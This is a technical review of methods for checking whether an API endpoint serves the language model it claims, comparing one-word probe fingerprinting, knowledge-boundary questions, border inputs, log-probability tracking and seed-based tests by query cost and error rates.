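In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) calculated the exact probability that open models give each whole number when asked for a random one. The answers are predictable mostly because of instruction tuning, the training that turns a program that continues text into one that follows requests. In all 15 pairs compared, the tuned model's answers were less evenly spread than the untuned model's. For a number from 1 to 30, the untuned Gemma 3 4B had a total variation distance of 0.135 from an even spread, while the tuned version's was 0.966, about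 the highest possible. When its reply had to begin with "Answer:", the tuned version chose 17 almost every time.

People have favourite numbers too. In surveys that the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka pooled, 28% of 1,770 people asked for a number from 0 to 9 chose 7. The psychologists suggested that people look for a number that seems spontaneous, and so avoid the ends of the range. Tuned models almost never pick the ends either. But they also avoid multiples of 10, which this theory doesn't predict and untuned models don't do. Imitation of people is therefore at most part of the explanation.

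A favourite answer that models share can't be used to tell them apart. When asked for a number from 1 to 10, models favoured 7 in 28 of Ansari's 33 combinations of tuned model and prompt format. For wider ranges, no number was the favourite in more than 42% of the combinations. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model chose 42 in 78% of 200 requests for a number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of its replies. Models from five other families favoured 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1.

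### Why few possible answers make the statistics cheap

In theory, detecting an unknown substitute takes more queries when there are more possible answers. One-word probes keep the number of possible answers small. For the typical probe and model in Bruckner's census, the answer was about as unpredictable as a coin toss.

Suppose the claimed model answers 47 in 71% of replies, the typical share for a favourite answer in that census, and the substitute does so in 10%. A verifier who sends seven queries and rejects the model if two or fewer replies are 47 will wrongly reject the claimed model 2.5% of the time and wrongly accept the substitute 2.6% of the time. Each reply uses about one output token.

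However, a single one-word reply can't reveal much. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* notes that a reply chosen from $n$ options carries at most $\log_2 n$ bits of information. When the paper's test, IRIS, was used to distinguish six sizes of the Qwen3 model, requests for one random binary digit never reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.95, even with 48 queries. The best requests for a short random string reached that level with a single query. A verifier who prefers one-word answers can compensate by using several different probes.

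### What 15 to 60 queries buy

Bruckner's test uses ten tasks, such as naming a random letter, a favourite colour or the result of a coin toss. Each comes in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which makes 40 probes. For each probe, the verifier compares the endpoint's answers with the reference's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_y P(y)\log_2\frac{P(y)}{M(y)}+\tfrac12\sum_y Q(y)\log_2\frac{Q(y)}{M(y)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

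The divergence is 0 if the two distributions are equal and 1 if they have no answer in common. If one model answers "blue" 80% of the time and "green" 20%, and the other does the reverse, the divergence is 0.28. The verifier averages the divergence over all the probes and accepts the claim if the average is below a threshold.

To measure the error rates, Bruckner split each model's answers into two halves, taking alternate repeats so that both halves covered the same period. Comparing a model's two halves gave 165 honest trials, and comparing halves of different models gave 27,060 substitutions. A half usually held 15 answers per probe, so the results translate into queries as follows:

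| Probes | Queries | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

With 15 queries, the verifier rejects nearly one in four honest endpoints and passes nearly one in four substitutes. With 60 queries, both error rates fall to about one in eight, ranging from 9% to 18% depending on which four probes the verifier uses. That accuracy may be enough for a customer choosing between relays, but not for a public accusation. If 50 of every 1,000 endpoints served a substitute model, the 60-query test would flag about 43 of them along with 125 honest ones.

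Going from 60 queries to 600 only about halves the error rate, although independent evidence should reduce it much faster. This is probably partly because Bruckner uses one threshold for all models. Two samples from the same model differ by chance, and if each has $n$ answers spread over $k$ possibilities, their average divergence is roughly $(k-1)/(2.8n)$. With 15 answers per sample, that is about 0.02 for a model that uses two answers and 0.2 for one that uses ten. An endpoint that serves the claimed model is therefore more likely to fail the test if that model gives varied answers, and adding probes doesn't remove this bias.

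Some pairs of models are also very hard to tell apart. The software company Writer sells Palmyra X5 as its own model, but Palmyra's answers were as close to those of Alibaba's Qwen3 235B as two halves of a typical model's answers are to each other.

The table probably overstates how well the test works, because both halves came from the same mix of providers. When Bruckner took the reference from a different provider of the same model, the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.971 to 0.880.

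### Five probes and a p-value

Miao and colleagues avoid the bias against varied answers by using the chi-squared test, whose threshold rises with the number of different answers. Their method, distributional fingerprint auditing, uses five probes, two in Chinese and three in English. In each, the model is told to pick from a fixed set, such as letters, numbers or colours. Replies that break the format count as a separate category, so a failure to follow instructions is also evidence. The verifier computes a p-value for each probe and combines them with the Cauchy combination test.

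The team tested 16 current models, treating each in turn as the claimed model and the other 15 as substitutes. They ran 1,000 audits of each of the 240 ordered pairs. With 50 repeats of each probe, or 250 queries in total, the average p-value was below 0.005 for every pair. The evidence was weakest when Tencent's Hy3 was served in place of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a tempting substitution because Hy3 costs about a tenth as much.

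Miao and colleagues give the share of correct verdicts at smaller query budgets for four claimed models. With 10 repeats, or 50 queries, the share was close to 100% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, 97.8% for DeepSeek Flash and 91.5% for GLM-5.3. If the test rejected honest endpoints 5% of the time, it missed an average of 2% of substitutes for DeepSeek Flash and 9% for GLM-5.3. The 9% average could mean that the test always missed one of the 15 substitutes, missed another a third of the time and caught all the rest.

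The false-alarm rate is less certain at 50 queries, because rare answers distort the chi-squared test even more with 10 repeats of each probe than with 50. Suppose the answers to a probe fall into ten categories, and one category accounts for 3 of the 1,000 stored replies. If that answer appears once among the endpoint's ten replies, it adds 23 to the statistic, which is enough to reject the claim unless the other probes fit unusually well. This answer would appear for 3% of honest endpoints, and the chance of a false alarm would be higher with several rare answers.

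After a rejection, the verifier can ask which model the endpoint serves and how often. Let $n_j(z)$ be the number of times the endpoint gave answer $z$ to probe $j$, and let $P_j(z)$ and $Q_{s,j}(z)$ be the stored shares of that answer for the claimed model and for candidate $s$. If the provider sends a share $\pi$ of requests to candidate $s$, the log-likelihood of the answers is

$$\ell(s,\pi)=\sum_j\sum_z n_j(z)\,\ln\big[(1-\pi)\,P_j(z)+\pi\,Q_{s,j}(z)\big]$$

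The verifier picks the candidate and the share that make this largest. When the provider substituted every answer, the verifier identified the right one of 15 candidates 63% of the time with 5 queries, 98% with 25 and 99.9% with 50. Estimating the share takes far more queries. When the provider substituted half the answers, the typical error was 6 percentage points with 250 queries and 3 points with 1,000. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of queries, so it would be about 14 points with 50 queries.

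These estimates come from simulations that drew the endpoint's answers from the same stored frequencies used to score them. A real audit would also face errors in the reference and changes in the models since the verifier collected it, and the substitute might not be on the list.

A 250-query audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048 for these four models. Collecting the stored reference answers costs up to $0.96 per model.

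### Many questions, asked once

Parikh asks many different questions, often only once each. The 96 questions have the form "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." The verifier stores eight answers to each question from each of 94 models. Most models give the same few popular answers, but each also has its own pattern of answers. For example, one model may repeatedly output "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, where others output "lavender".

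To score a candidate model $m$, let $n_m(c,a)$ be the number of times it gave answer $a$ to question $c$ in the stored data, $N_m(c)$ its total number of stored answers to that question, and $V_c$ the number of different answers that all the models gave, plus one. The score adds up the endpoint's answers:

$$S_m=\sum_{(c,a)}\ln\frac{n_m(c,a)+0.1}{N_m(c)+0.1\,V_c}$$

The verifier picks the model with the highest score. Suppose $V_c$ is 20 and the verifier has six stored answers per model. If all six of one candidate's answers are "petrichor", the fraction for that answer is 6.1/8. If none of another candidate's are, its fraction is 0.1/8. A single "petrichor" from the endpoint therefore favours the first candidate over the second by a factor of 61. Adding 0.1 to every count prevents one unexpected answer from ruling a model out.

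With 40 answers, Parikh's method identified the correct model among the 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. Asking new questions improved accuracy more than repeating questions. With 20 queries, accuracy was 78.2% when the method asked 20 questions once each and 68.0% when it asked 10 questions twice each. With 40 queries, the gap was smaller (92.5% versus 90.7%).

Parikh also compared the likelihood score with two simpler rules, again asking 40 questions once each, but from a slightly smaller set. The likelihood score reached 92%, Jensen–Shannon distance 65%, and counting matches with each model's most common answer 76%. A distance between distributions is hard to estimate from one reply per question, and counting matches ignores the rarer answers that separate models best. Bruckner's 60-query results might therefore improve with more probes, fewer repeats and a likelihood score, but Bruckner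 varied only the number of probes.

Choosing good questions also improves accuracy. Parikh chose ten questions using half of the stored answers and tested them on the other half. Asking each question twice gave 81.1% accuracy, compared with 67.5% for random questions. In a small blind test on another host, asking the best twenty questions twice each identified 8 of 10 models. Asking all the questions identified all 10 but took nearly 200 queries.

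### Why accuracy on a list is not a false-alarm rate

Before these tests, *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) used eight prompts to identify which of 42 model versions an application was running, with over 95% accuracy. The researchers looked for prompts that draw different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model under different hidden instructions and sampling settings. Questions such as "When were you last updated?" work well because models often make up the answer, and the invented answers differ between models. A trained classifier processed all eight replies together, and some prompts that revealed little on their own improved the result when combined with others.

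If the verifier rejects an endpoint whenever the classifier names a model other than the claimed one, an accuracy of 95% means an average false-alarm rate of 5%, but the rate can differ greatly between models. A classifier that always got two of the 42 versions wrong and the rest right would still be 95% accurate, yet every honest provider of those two versions would fail. The false-alarm rate also depends on which other models are on the classifier's list. Adding a close relative of the claimed model makes an honest endpoint more likely to fail.

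Misses are just as hard to control. If an unlisted substitute resembles the claimed model more than it resembles any other listed model, it passes however many queries the verifier sends. Pasquini and colleagues also built a version that turns the replies into a numerical signature and can add new models without retraining, but it still needs a threshold for how close a match must be. Parikh's method has the same limitation with unlisted models, and Parikh has not tested whether it can recognise that a model is missing from the list. The method's 92.5% accuracy with 40 queries implies that 7.5% of honest endpoints would fail, averaged over the 94 models.

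Fang and colleagues show how far accuracy and false alarms can diverge. They added their 16 models to the LLMmap library and tested an honest endpoint for each. LLMmap named the wrong model for 5 of the 16. With so few trials, the true false alarm rate could be anywhere from 11% to 59%, but even 11% is well above 5%. These models are newer than those the classifier was trained on, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy.

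The remedy is to keep the classifier's score but set its threshold using samples known to come from the claimed model, as IRIS does. But when Fang and colleagues ran IRIS with a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%, it still rejected 4 of the 16 endpoints that were serving the claimed model.

### Facts at the edge of a model's knowledge

Fang and colleagues ask models for facts instead of arbitrary choices. Their knowledge-boundary test, KBF, uses questions obscure enough for models to disagree, but not so obscure that the claimed model keeps changing its answer. The answer doesn't have to be correct, as long as the claimed model repeats it. One question is about the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, a silicon compound, for which the stored answer from GPT-5.4 is 126°C.

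In a check with four models, each model repeated its own one-word answers to questions of medium difficulty 84–93% of the time, while the other models gave those answers 44–79% of the time. Easier questions separated the models less well because the models agreed with each other 78–96% of the time. On harder questions, a model repeated its own answers only 39–45% of the time.

The verifier prompts the reference to propose numerical facts in 15 subjects, such as chemistry, biology and programming, and turns them into fill-in-the-blank questions. A question stays in the set only if the reference gives the same answer three times, once at temperature 0 and twice at 0.7. For most claimed models, the verifier also drops questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way. The reference then answers the set once more, and the verifier counts how many answers differ from the stored ones and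 uses this count to compute $p_0$, a 99% upper confidence bound on the reference's rate of disagreement with itself. The endpoint fails if its answers differ from the stored ones so often that a binomial distribution with rate $p_0$ would produce at least that many disagreements less than 5% of the time.

For GPT-5.4, the set had 317 questions, and the reference's own answers disagreed on 1.6% of them, or about 5. This puts $p_0$ at about 4.1%, so the endpoint fails at 20 or more disagreements. An endpoint serving the claimed model should produce about 5, which leaves room for harmless differences.

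KBF puts up to ten questions into each request. The sets for the 16 models had 105 to 681 questions, so an audit takes roughly 11 to 70 requests, plus a few more because each request covers only one subject. Auditing most models therefore takes no more than a few dozen requests, although it collects hundreds of answers.

The test detected all 155 substitutions in which the served model was cheaper than the claimed one or in the same price class. It came closest to missing a substitution between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, two models from the same family. All 16 endpoints serving the claimed model passed, as did all 28 in a second round with new questions in September 2026. Based on those 28 passes, the 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 10%.

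KBF detects swaps less reliably when the served model is stronger than the claimed one, because the stronger model gets many of the same facts right. It missed 13 of 85 such swaps, and GPT-4.1-nano was the claimed model in 10 of those 13. These misses matter less than other misses would, because a provider has little reason to serve a stronger model than it claims.

Fang and colleagues also tried smaller sets of 200 questions, or about 20 requests. With GPT-5.4 as the claimed model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the substitute, the test detected the swap with 99 of 100 random sets. Without the rule that the reference must repeat its answer, it succeeded with only 49. With Sonnet 4.6 as the claimed model and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the substitute, the test succeeded with 95 sets, but with only 38 when the verifier kept questions that the small model answered the same way. These experiments reused stored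 answers, so they show how much the choice of questions matters but not how much endpoints vary from day to day.

The binomial rule treats all the answers as independent. If a provider substitutes another model on only some requests, this assumption fails, because all ten answers in a request come from the same model. For this case, Fang and colleagues treat each request as one observation. Let $A_b$ be the share of wrong answers (those that differ from the stored ones) when the reference answers request $b$ again, and let $Y_{b1}$ and $Y_{b2}$ be the shares when the endpoint answers it twice. The test statistic is

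$$T=\sum_b\big[\operatorname{sgn}(Y_{b1}-A_b)+\operatorname{sgn}(Y_{b2}-A_b)\big]$$

where sgn is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. $T$ is large if the endpoint usually does worse than the reference on the same request. To get a p-value, the verifier repeatedly picks one of the three shares for each request at random, treats it as the reference's, and recomputes $T$.

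In simulations with eight pairs of models, this test detected the substitution 95% of the time once the provider sent 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model. For substitutes in the claimed model's own class, the required share was 22% to 55%. Asking each question once instead of twice halves the number of queries but raises these shares. For example, when GLM-5 stood in for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the required share rose from 55% to 75%. The simulations mixed stored answers from both models at random, which assumes that the provider doesn't choose which requests to substitute.

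### The methods side by side

| Method | Queries to the endpoint | Queries to the reference | Errors | Hardest cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruckner | 60 or 600 | As many again | 13.2% or 7.3% (equal error rate) | Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 235B |
| Miao and colleagues | 50 or 250 | 5,000 | Up to 8.5%, or under 0.5%, wrong verdicts | Hy3 served as GLM-5.3 |
| Parikh | 40 | 768 for each of 94 models | 7.5% of models misnamed | Models from one family |
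| Fang and colleagues | About 11 to 70 | At least four times as many | 0 of 16 false alarms, 0 of 155 misses | A stronger model served as a weaker one |
| Pasquini and colleagues | 8 | Training data from 42 versions | Under 5% misnamed; 5 of 16 false alarms in a later test | Models not on the list |

The error columns measure different things on different models, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. Most of the methods need fewer queries to the endpoint because they do more work on the reference, which is worthwhile when the verifier audits many endpoints advertised as the same model.

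The type of answer may matter more than the choice of statistic. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* applied the maximum mean discrepancy test of Gao and colleagues to strings of 16 random binary digits instead of paragraphs. With eight queries, the test distinguished the six sizes of Qwen3 with an area under the ROC curve of 0.993. The rank test reached 0.726 on the same strings.

All of these results concern swaps between different models, and the reduction in queries may not carry over to subtler changes. Fang and colleagues tested KBF on nine endpoints that served quantized versions of the claimed model, and all nine passed. That is the right result for a verifier who accepts quantization, but a verifier who wants to detect it needs a more sensitive test.

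## Can better-chosen inputs or token probabilities cut the number of queries?

One-word tests separate different models well, but a slightly altered copy of the claimed model can pass them, as all nine quantized endpoints did in the knowledge-boundary test. On most prompts, one answer is much more likely than the others, and it remains the most likely after a small change to the model. Chauvin and colleagues therefore search for border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie for the highest logit at the start of the answer. At a temperature near zero, even a tiny change to the model can break the tie and shift the output to one of the tied tokens.

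### Why a tie is so sensitive

Suppose two tokens have equal logits, and the provider alters the model so that one token's logit is 0.01 higher than the other's. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%. A verifier who knew both probabilities would need about 430,000 queries to keep the false-positive and false-negative rates at 5%. Lowering the temperature widens the difference in probability. At $T=0.01$ the token's probability is 73%, and about 45 queries are enough. At $T=0.001$ it is 99.995%, and five queries are enough, because the original model would output that token five times in a row only 3% of the time.

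If one token had led by a full point before the change, both versions would output it practically every time at these low temperatures, and the verifier would learn nothing. For two tokens, the signal-to-noise ratio that Chauvin and colleagues derive reduces to

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{\delta^2\,p(1-p)}{T^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the gap between the logits and $p$ is the probability of one of the tokens. In a tie, $p(1-p)$ stays at 1/4 as $T$ shrinks, so the ratio grows without limit. If one token leads by $\Delta$, then $p(1-p)$ is roughly $e^{-\Delta/T}$, which shrinks much faster than $T^2$, and the ratio falls to zero. The team proves that the same split occurs with any number of tokens and almost any direction of change.

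Chauvin and colleagues find many tied logits, although logits are real numbers and exact ties should almost never happen. They attribute the ties to rounding and to the small variations in the serving stack. At temperature 0 the software makes no random draw, so the answer alternates only because those variations give one token or the other the higher logit.

### Finding border inputs

The search needs only text answers. The verifier sends very short prompts, ideally one token long, three times each at temperature 0, and keeps every prompt that gives more than one answer. In laboratory tests on nine open models, this search found 105 to 1,182 border inputs among 20,000 prompts (0.5–6%).

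The limit of three tries per prompt was chosen to keep the number of queries low, but a limit of two would do almost as well. If 1% of prompts are evenly tied and the verifier stops as soon as two answers differ, finding one border input takes about 399 queries with up to three tries per prompt, 400 with two and 456 with four.

The team also searched 131 commercial endpoints, mostly cheap ones. With 1,000 prompts per endpoint, it found at least one border input on 73% of them and at least five on 66%. Doubling the number of prompts raised these shares by only about three percentage points. Some endpoints hide the start of the output because the model reasons first and the provider withholds the reasoning.

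### The rejection rule and its errors

Once the verifier has a border input, it samples that input $n_1$ times at the start and $n_2$ times later. It reports a change if the two sets of observed tokens differ, regardless of how often each token appeared.

Suppose the unchanged model picks evenly among $k$ tied tokens. A false alarm then requires at least one sample to miss at least one of the tokens, so

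$$\Pr(\text{false alarm})\le k\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^{n_1}+k\left(1-\tfrac1k\right)^{n_2}$$

If the altered model picks evenly among $k_2$ tokens, $c$ of which it shares with the original's $k_1$, the rule misses the change only if every answer in both samples is a shared token:

$$\Pr(\text{miss})\le\left(\frac{c}{k_1}\right)^{n_1}\left(\frac{c}{k_2}\right)^{n_2}$$

With two tied tokens and ten samples before and after, the false-alarm rate is at most $4/2^{10}$, or 0.4%. If the altered model always gives one of the two tokens, the miss rate is at most $1/2^{10}$, or 0.1%. Chauvin and colleagues prove that no test in this situation can bring the sum of the two error rates below $1/2^{11}$, or 0.05%. The bounds for their rule add up to about ten times that, but each extra sample on each side halves them, so three or four more bring the total down to about 0.05%. With three tied tokens, ten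 samples on each side give about 10% false alarms.

These figures depend heavily on the two tokens being equally likely. If one token appears only 10% of the time, ten samples will all lack it with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. Often one set of ten will contain it and the other won't, and the rule will then reject an unchanged endpoint. The table gives exact calculations for two tokens and ten samples on each side. The misses are for an altered model that always outputs the more common token.

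| Share of the rarer token | Chance that the three-try search keeps the prompt | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 63% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 48% | 19% | 11% |
| 10% | 27% | 45% | 35% |

The search favours even ties but also accepts many uneven ones, and numerical noise will not necessarily split the answers evenly. The split could also change with server load, and queries sent close together may not be independent.

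A verifier can avoid assuming an even tie by counting the tokens and using a permutation test. With ten samples on each side, a two-sided 5% test detects a collapse from an even tie to one token only 62% of the time. With twenty on each side, it detects the collapse 99% of the time, which seems to justify the ten extra queries. If the queries are independent, the test's false-alarm rate stays within 5% however uneven the tie is.

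### How the method performed

Chauvin and colleagues needed a score with an adjustable threshold for their experiments, so instead of the set rule they used the total variation distance between the two samples' token frequencies, averaged over five border inputs. They collected 50 reference answers per prompt but only three new answers per prompt, or 15 queries per test. Three draws from an even tie all agree 25% of the time, so with three answers to each of five prompts, the set rule would raise a false alarm in about three tests out of four.

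Averaging the distance across prompts fixes this. If the reference answers split evenly, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5 and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. An unchanged endpoint reaches 0.5 on all five prompts in only 0.1% of tests, while a model that has collapsed to a single answer token on each prompt always does. Uneven splits are still a problem. On a prompt with a 90–10 split, a model that has lost the rarer token scores 0.1, which is less than the unchanged model's average of 0.15.

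The team altered its nine models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding noise. The mildest change deleted about one weight in a million. The 15-query border-input test reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.90, and running it hourly would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. For the same money, the best competing text-only method, a temperature-0 version of the Hamming test, reached 0.61. Reaching 0.88 with that method would cost $67 a year. On models fine-tuned for a single step, the border-input test still reached 0.87.

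The team sampled live endpoints once a day and reported a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. Each report therefore required about 60 queries after the change, compared with 15 for a single test.

Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, reports that the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit as the temperature falls towards zero, but that many providers' endpoints behave differently at exactly zero. He suspects that some providers hard-code special behaviour at zero, but doubts that this fully explains the difference. Whatever the cause, a verifier should use the same temperature for both samples.

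To save queries this way, the verifier needs earlier access to the endpoint being tested. Finding border inputs can take thousands of queries, so the method reduces the total only when the verifier repeats the test many times. The verifier also can't search for border inputs on the developer's official endpoint and use them to test a relay. A prompt that was a border input on one provider's endpoint had only 2.4 times the odds of being one on another provider's endpoint for the same model, compared with a prompt that wasn't. If 1% of ordinary prompts are border inputs on the relay, only about 2.4% of the border inputs found on the official endpoint would also be border inputs on the relay. An honest relay would give a single answer to nearly all of them and look like a changed model. Chauvin and colleagues found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own endpoint and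 none on Amazon's.

### What returned probabilities add

If a model produces a certain token with probability 0.3, each text answer shows only whether that token appeared. Estimating the probability by counting how often it appears takes 2,100 answers for a standard error of 0.01. An endpoint that returns log-probabilities gives the probability in every answer, for several tokens at once, and the only noise comes from the serving stack.

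*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, by four members of the same team, turns this into a test. The verifier sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output with its log-probabilities, and repeats this $N$ times in each of two periods. Endpoints list only their most likely tokens, so a token may be missing from some answers. The verifier then fills the gap with the lowest value in that answer, since the true value can't be higher. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log-probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, and $m$ tokens appear in all, the test statistic is

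$$S=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

A permutation test gives the p-value.

Suppose the average log-probabilities of two tokens move from −0.40 and −1.20 to −0.43 and −1.13. The statistic, the mean absolute change, is 0.05. If a single log-probability varies by about 0.02 between answers, an average over ten answers varies by only about 0.006, so the shift is easy to detect. The same shift lowers the first token's probability from 67.0% to 65.1%. A verifier who sees only the text and counts how often that token appears would need about 6,200 answers to detect the change with 5% error rates.

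With ten answers from each period, log-probability tracking reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.915 on the 290 altered models, compared with 0.67 for the Hamming test. A third method, which compared scores on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, reached 0.878 but used thousands of times as many tokens. Log-probability tracking could detect the deletion of one weight in 1,024. The choice of prompt hardly mattered, since prompts of up to 33 tokens raised the score by only about 0.01. All three methods were poor at detecting low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources and changes the weights far less than ordinary fine-tuning. In one small model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

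The paper puts the cost of hourly monitoring with log-probabilities at $0.14 a year, against $146 for the Hamming test. That covers one query an hour, so the verifier needs ten hours to collect a new sample. Ten queries an hour would cost about $1.40 a year, not far below the $2.20 for border inputs. The two methods need similar numbers of queries per test, and the main advantage of log-probabilities is that the verifier doesn't have to search for special prompts.

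However, the provider has to expose the probabilities. When the team asked 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter for them, 164 (23%) returned them, for between 5 and 20 tokens each. A provider can also make the method more expensive, as OpenAI did in September 2025 when it began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter. A full probability vector would be more informative still, because its possible values lie in a subspace that differs between models, but endpoints don't return one. A verifier can score returned text with a local copy of the claimed model, as *API-TAIL* does with 200 requests per audit, but this doesn't reveal the probabilities the served model assigned.

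Such a sensitive test also reacts to new chips and software updates, so for live monitoring the team replaced the permutation test's threshold with a much stricter one. They compared each 24-hour window with the next and flagged a change only if $S$ exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The test's laboratory sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to which changes it would report on a real service.

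### What a shared random seed adds

Text answers are weak evidence mainly because many different answers are acceptable. A shared random seed rules out most of them, because a verifier with a local copy of the model can then work out which token should have come next.

*DiFR* builds on a common sampling method, the Gumbel-max trick. For each token $i$, the software generates a random number $g_i$ from a fixed distribution and outputs the token with the highest value of

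$$z_i+T g_i$$

where $z_i$ is the logit. This gives exactly the usual probabilities, but once the seed is known, so are all the $g_i$. Suppose "sunny" has a logit of 2.0 and "dry" 1.5, the temperature is 1, and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the answer should be "dry". Without the seed, "sunny" would be unremarkable, since the model prefers it 62% of the time. With the seed, "sunny" is wrong by a margin of 0.3, much more than small numerical differences would normally explain.

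The verifier runs the provider's whole answer through the local copy, computes this margin at every position, caps extreme values and averages the results. The margin is zero wherever the tokens match, so the evidence comes from the few tokens that differ. In the experiments, honest servers matched the verifier on 97% to nearly 100% of tokens when they used the same serving software, while models with 4-bit weights matched on 92–93%.

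With 300 output tokens, the test distinguished 4-bit from 16-bit weights with an area under the ROC curve of 0.9993 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models. That area covers all thresholds, including ones with many false alarms. The paper also gives the area for false-alarm rates below 1%, converted in the table to average power over that range. The "8-bit cache" column covers storing the model's intermediate results in fewer bits.

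| Output tokens | 4-bit weights | 8-bit cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 59% | 8% | 0% |
| 300 | 95% | 18% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 44% | 0% |
| 3,000 | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Three hundred tokens fit into one long answer, so one query might be enough to detect 4-bit weights. But the experiment drew its tokens at random from many answers, and tokens from one answer probably carry less independent evidence. The earlier estimates for the rank test, on other models, are roughly 1,000 to 3,300 tokens. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of a small Qwen3 model and found that, with text alone, success also depends on the choice of probe.

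The failure to detect the wrong temperature is partly due to hardware. The honest baseline pooled servers with two types of chip, whose normal differences hid the small change. When the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. The team left one honest configuration with different serving software out of the baseline because its errors were as large as those from the 8-bit cache.

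A verifier without the seed can average the log-probabilities that the local copy assigns to the tokens, but detecting quantization this way takes about five to ten times as many samples as the seed-based test. The average is also easy to defeat. Lowering the temperature of a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B until its average matched the original's left this measure little better than chance, while the seed-based test still worked.

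The seed-based test works only if the provider lets users set the seed and discloses how its software uses it to choose tokens. The verifier also needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use the test to audit closed models. At temperature 0, anyone can test an open model without a seed by checking whether the provider always chose the most probable token. But a dishonest provider could serve the right model at temperature 0 and a cheaper one at every other temperature.

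Fewer tokens are needed if the provider cooperates more. In a variant called Activation-DiFR, the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal activations with each answer. Two tokens are then enough to detect 4-bit weights with an area under the ROC curve above 0.999, without a shared sampling seed. However, the record proves only that the claimed model processed the text. A provider could write the answer with a cheaper model, then run the claimed model over the finished text to produce a valid record. The provider would still have to run the claimed model, but processing a finished text is often three to five times faster than generating it.

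## What if the two models' outputs do not have the same dimensions?

To check a record of internal activations, the verifier compares two lists of numbers entry by entry. This works only if the lists have the same length and matching entries. Simpler outputs can fail to match too:

- One answer may be longer than the other.
- The two models may use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. The fifth token of one answer then doesn't line up with the fifth token of the other, and the probability vectors refer to different vocabularies.
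- Endpoints that return log-probabilities list only the most likely tokens, and two lists may have few tokens in common, or none.
- Internal vectors may differ in width. Llama 3 8B represents each token internally by 4,096 numbers, and Llama 3 70B by 8,192.
- An answer may be missing, be a refusal, or arrive in a form that the verifier's software can't parse.

The claimed model has a fixed width and vocabulary, so a vector of the wrong width or a log-probability list containing a token outside that vocabulary justifies rejection after one query, unless a software fault caused the mismatch. Other mismatches sometimes happen even when the endpoint is serving the claimed model, so the verifier has to decide before the test how to treat them.

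| Policy | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reject at the first mismatch | Rise with every query if honest endpoints ever cause mismatches | Few, if the substitute causes mismatches often |
| Discard the query | Stay at the chosen level if the same rule applies to the reference | Rise, because the sample shrinks and mismatches no longer count as evidence |
| Pad or truncate | Stay at the chosen level if both sides have the same length limit | Padding keeps length as evidence, truncation removes it |
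| Map both outputs to a shared representation | Stay at the chosen level | Usually rise, because the mapping loses detail |
| Count mismatches as a category of answer | Stay near the chosen level if the reference shows the honest mismatch rate | Fall if the two models' mismatch rates differ |

### Malformed answers

Suppose an honest endpoint gives a malformed answer to 1% of queries, for example a sentence where the probe asked for one word. A verifier who sends 40 queries and rejects at the first malformed answer will reject this endpoint with probability $1-0.99^{40}$, or 33%. Requiring more malformed answers before rejecting reduces false alarms but lets more substitutes pass. The last column below is for a substitute that gives malformed answers 10% of the time.

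| Malformed answers needed to reject | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.1% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 6.1% | 8.0% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 22.3% |

The right threshold depends on the honest rate, which the verifier has to estimate from the reference. If the honest rate is 3% instead of 1%, the three-answer rule raises false alarms in 11.8% of tests. The calculation also assumes independent failures, but an overloaded server can fail many times in a row.

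Discarding malformed answers avoids these false alarms but can remove the only evidence of a substitution. If the two models' well-formed answers have the same distribution, a 5% test on those answers alone will miss the substitute 95% of the time. Discarding refusals is more worrying. Suppose the claimed model refuses 36 of 40 harmful requests and a version without safeguards refuses 2. A verifier who discards refusals ignores this difference and has only four reference answers left to compare. Repeating each query until the answer is well-formed also discards the evidence, and it uses more queries.

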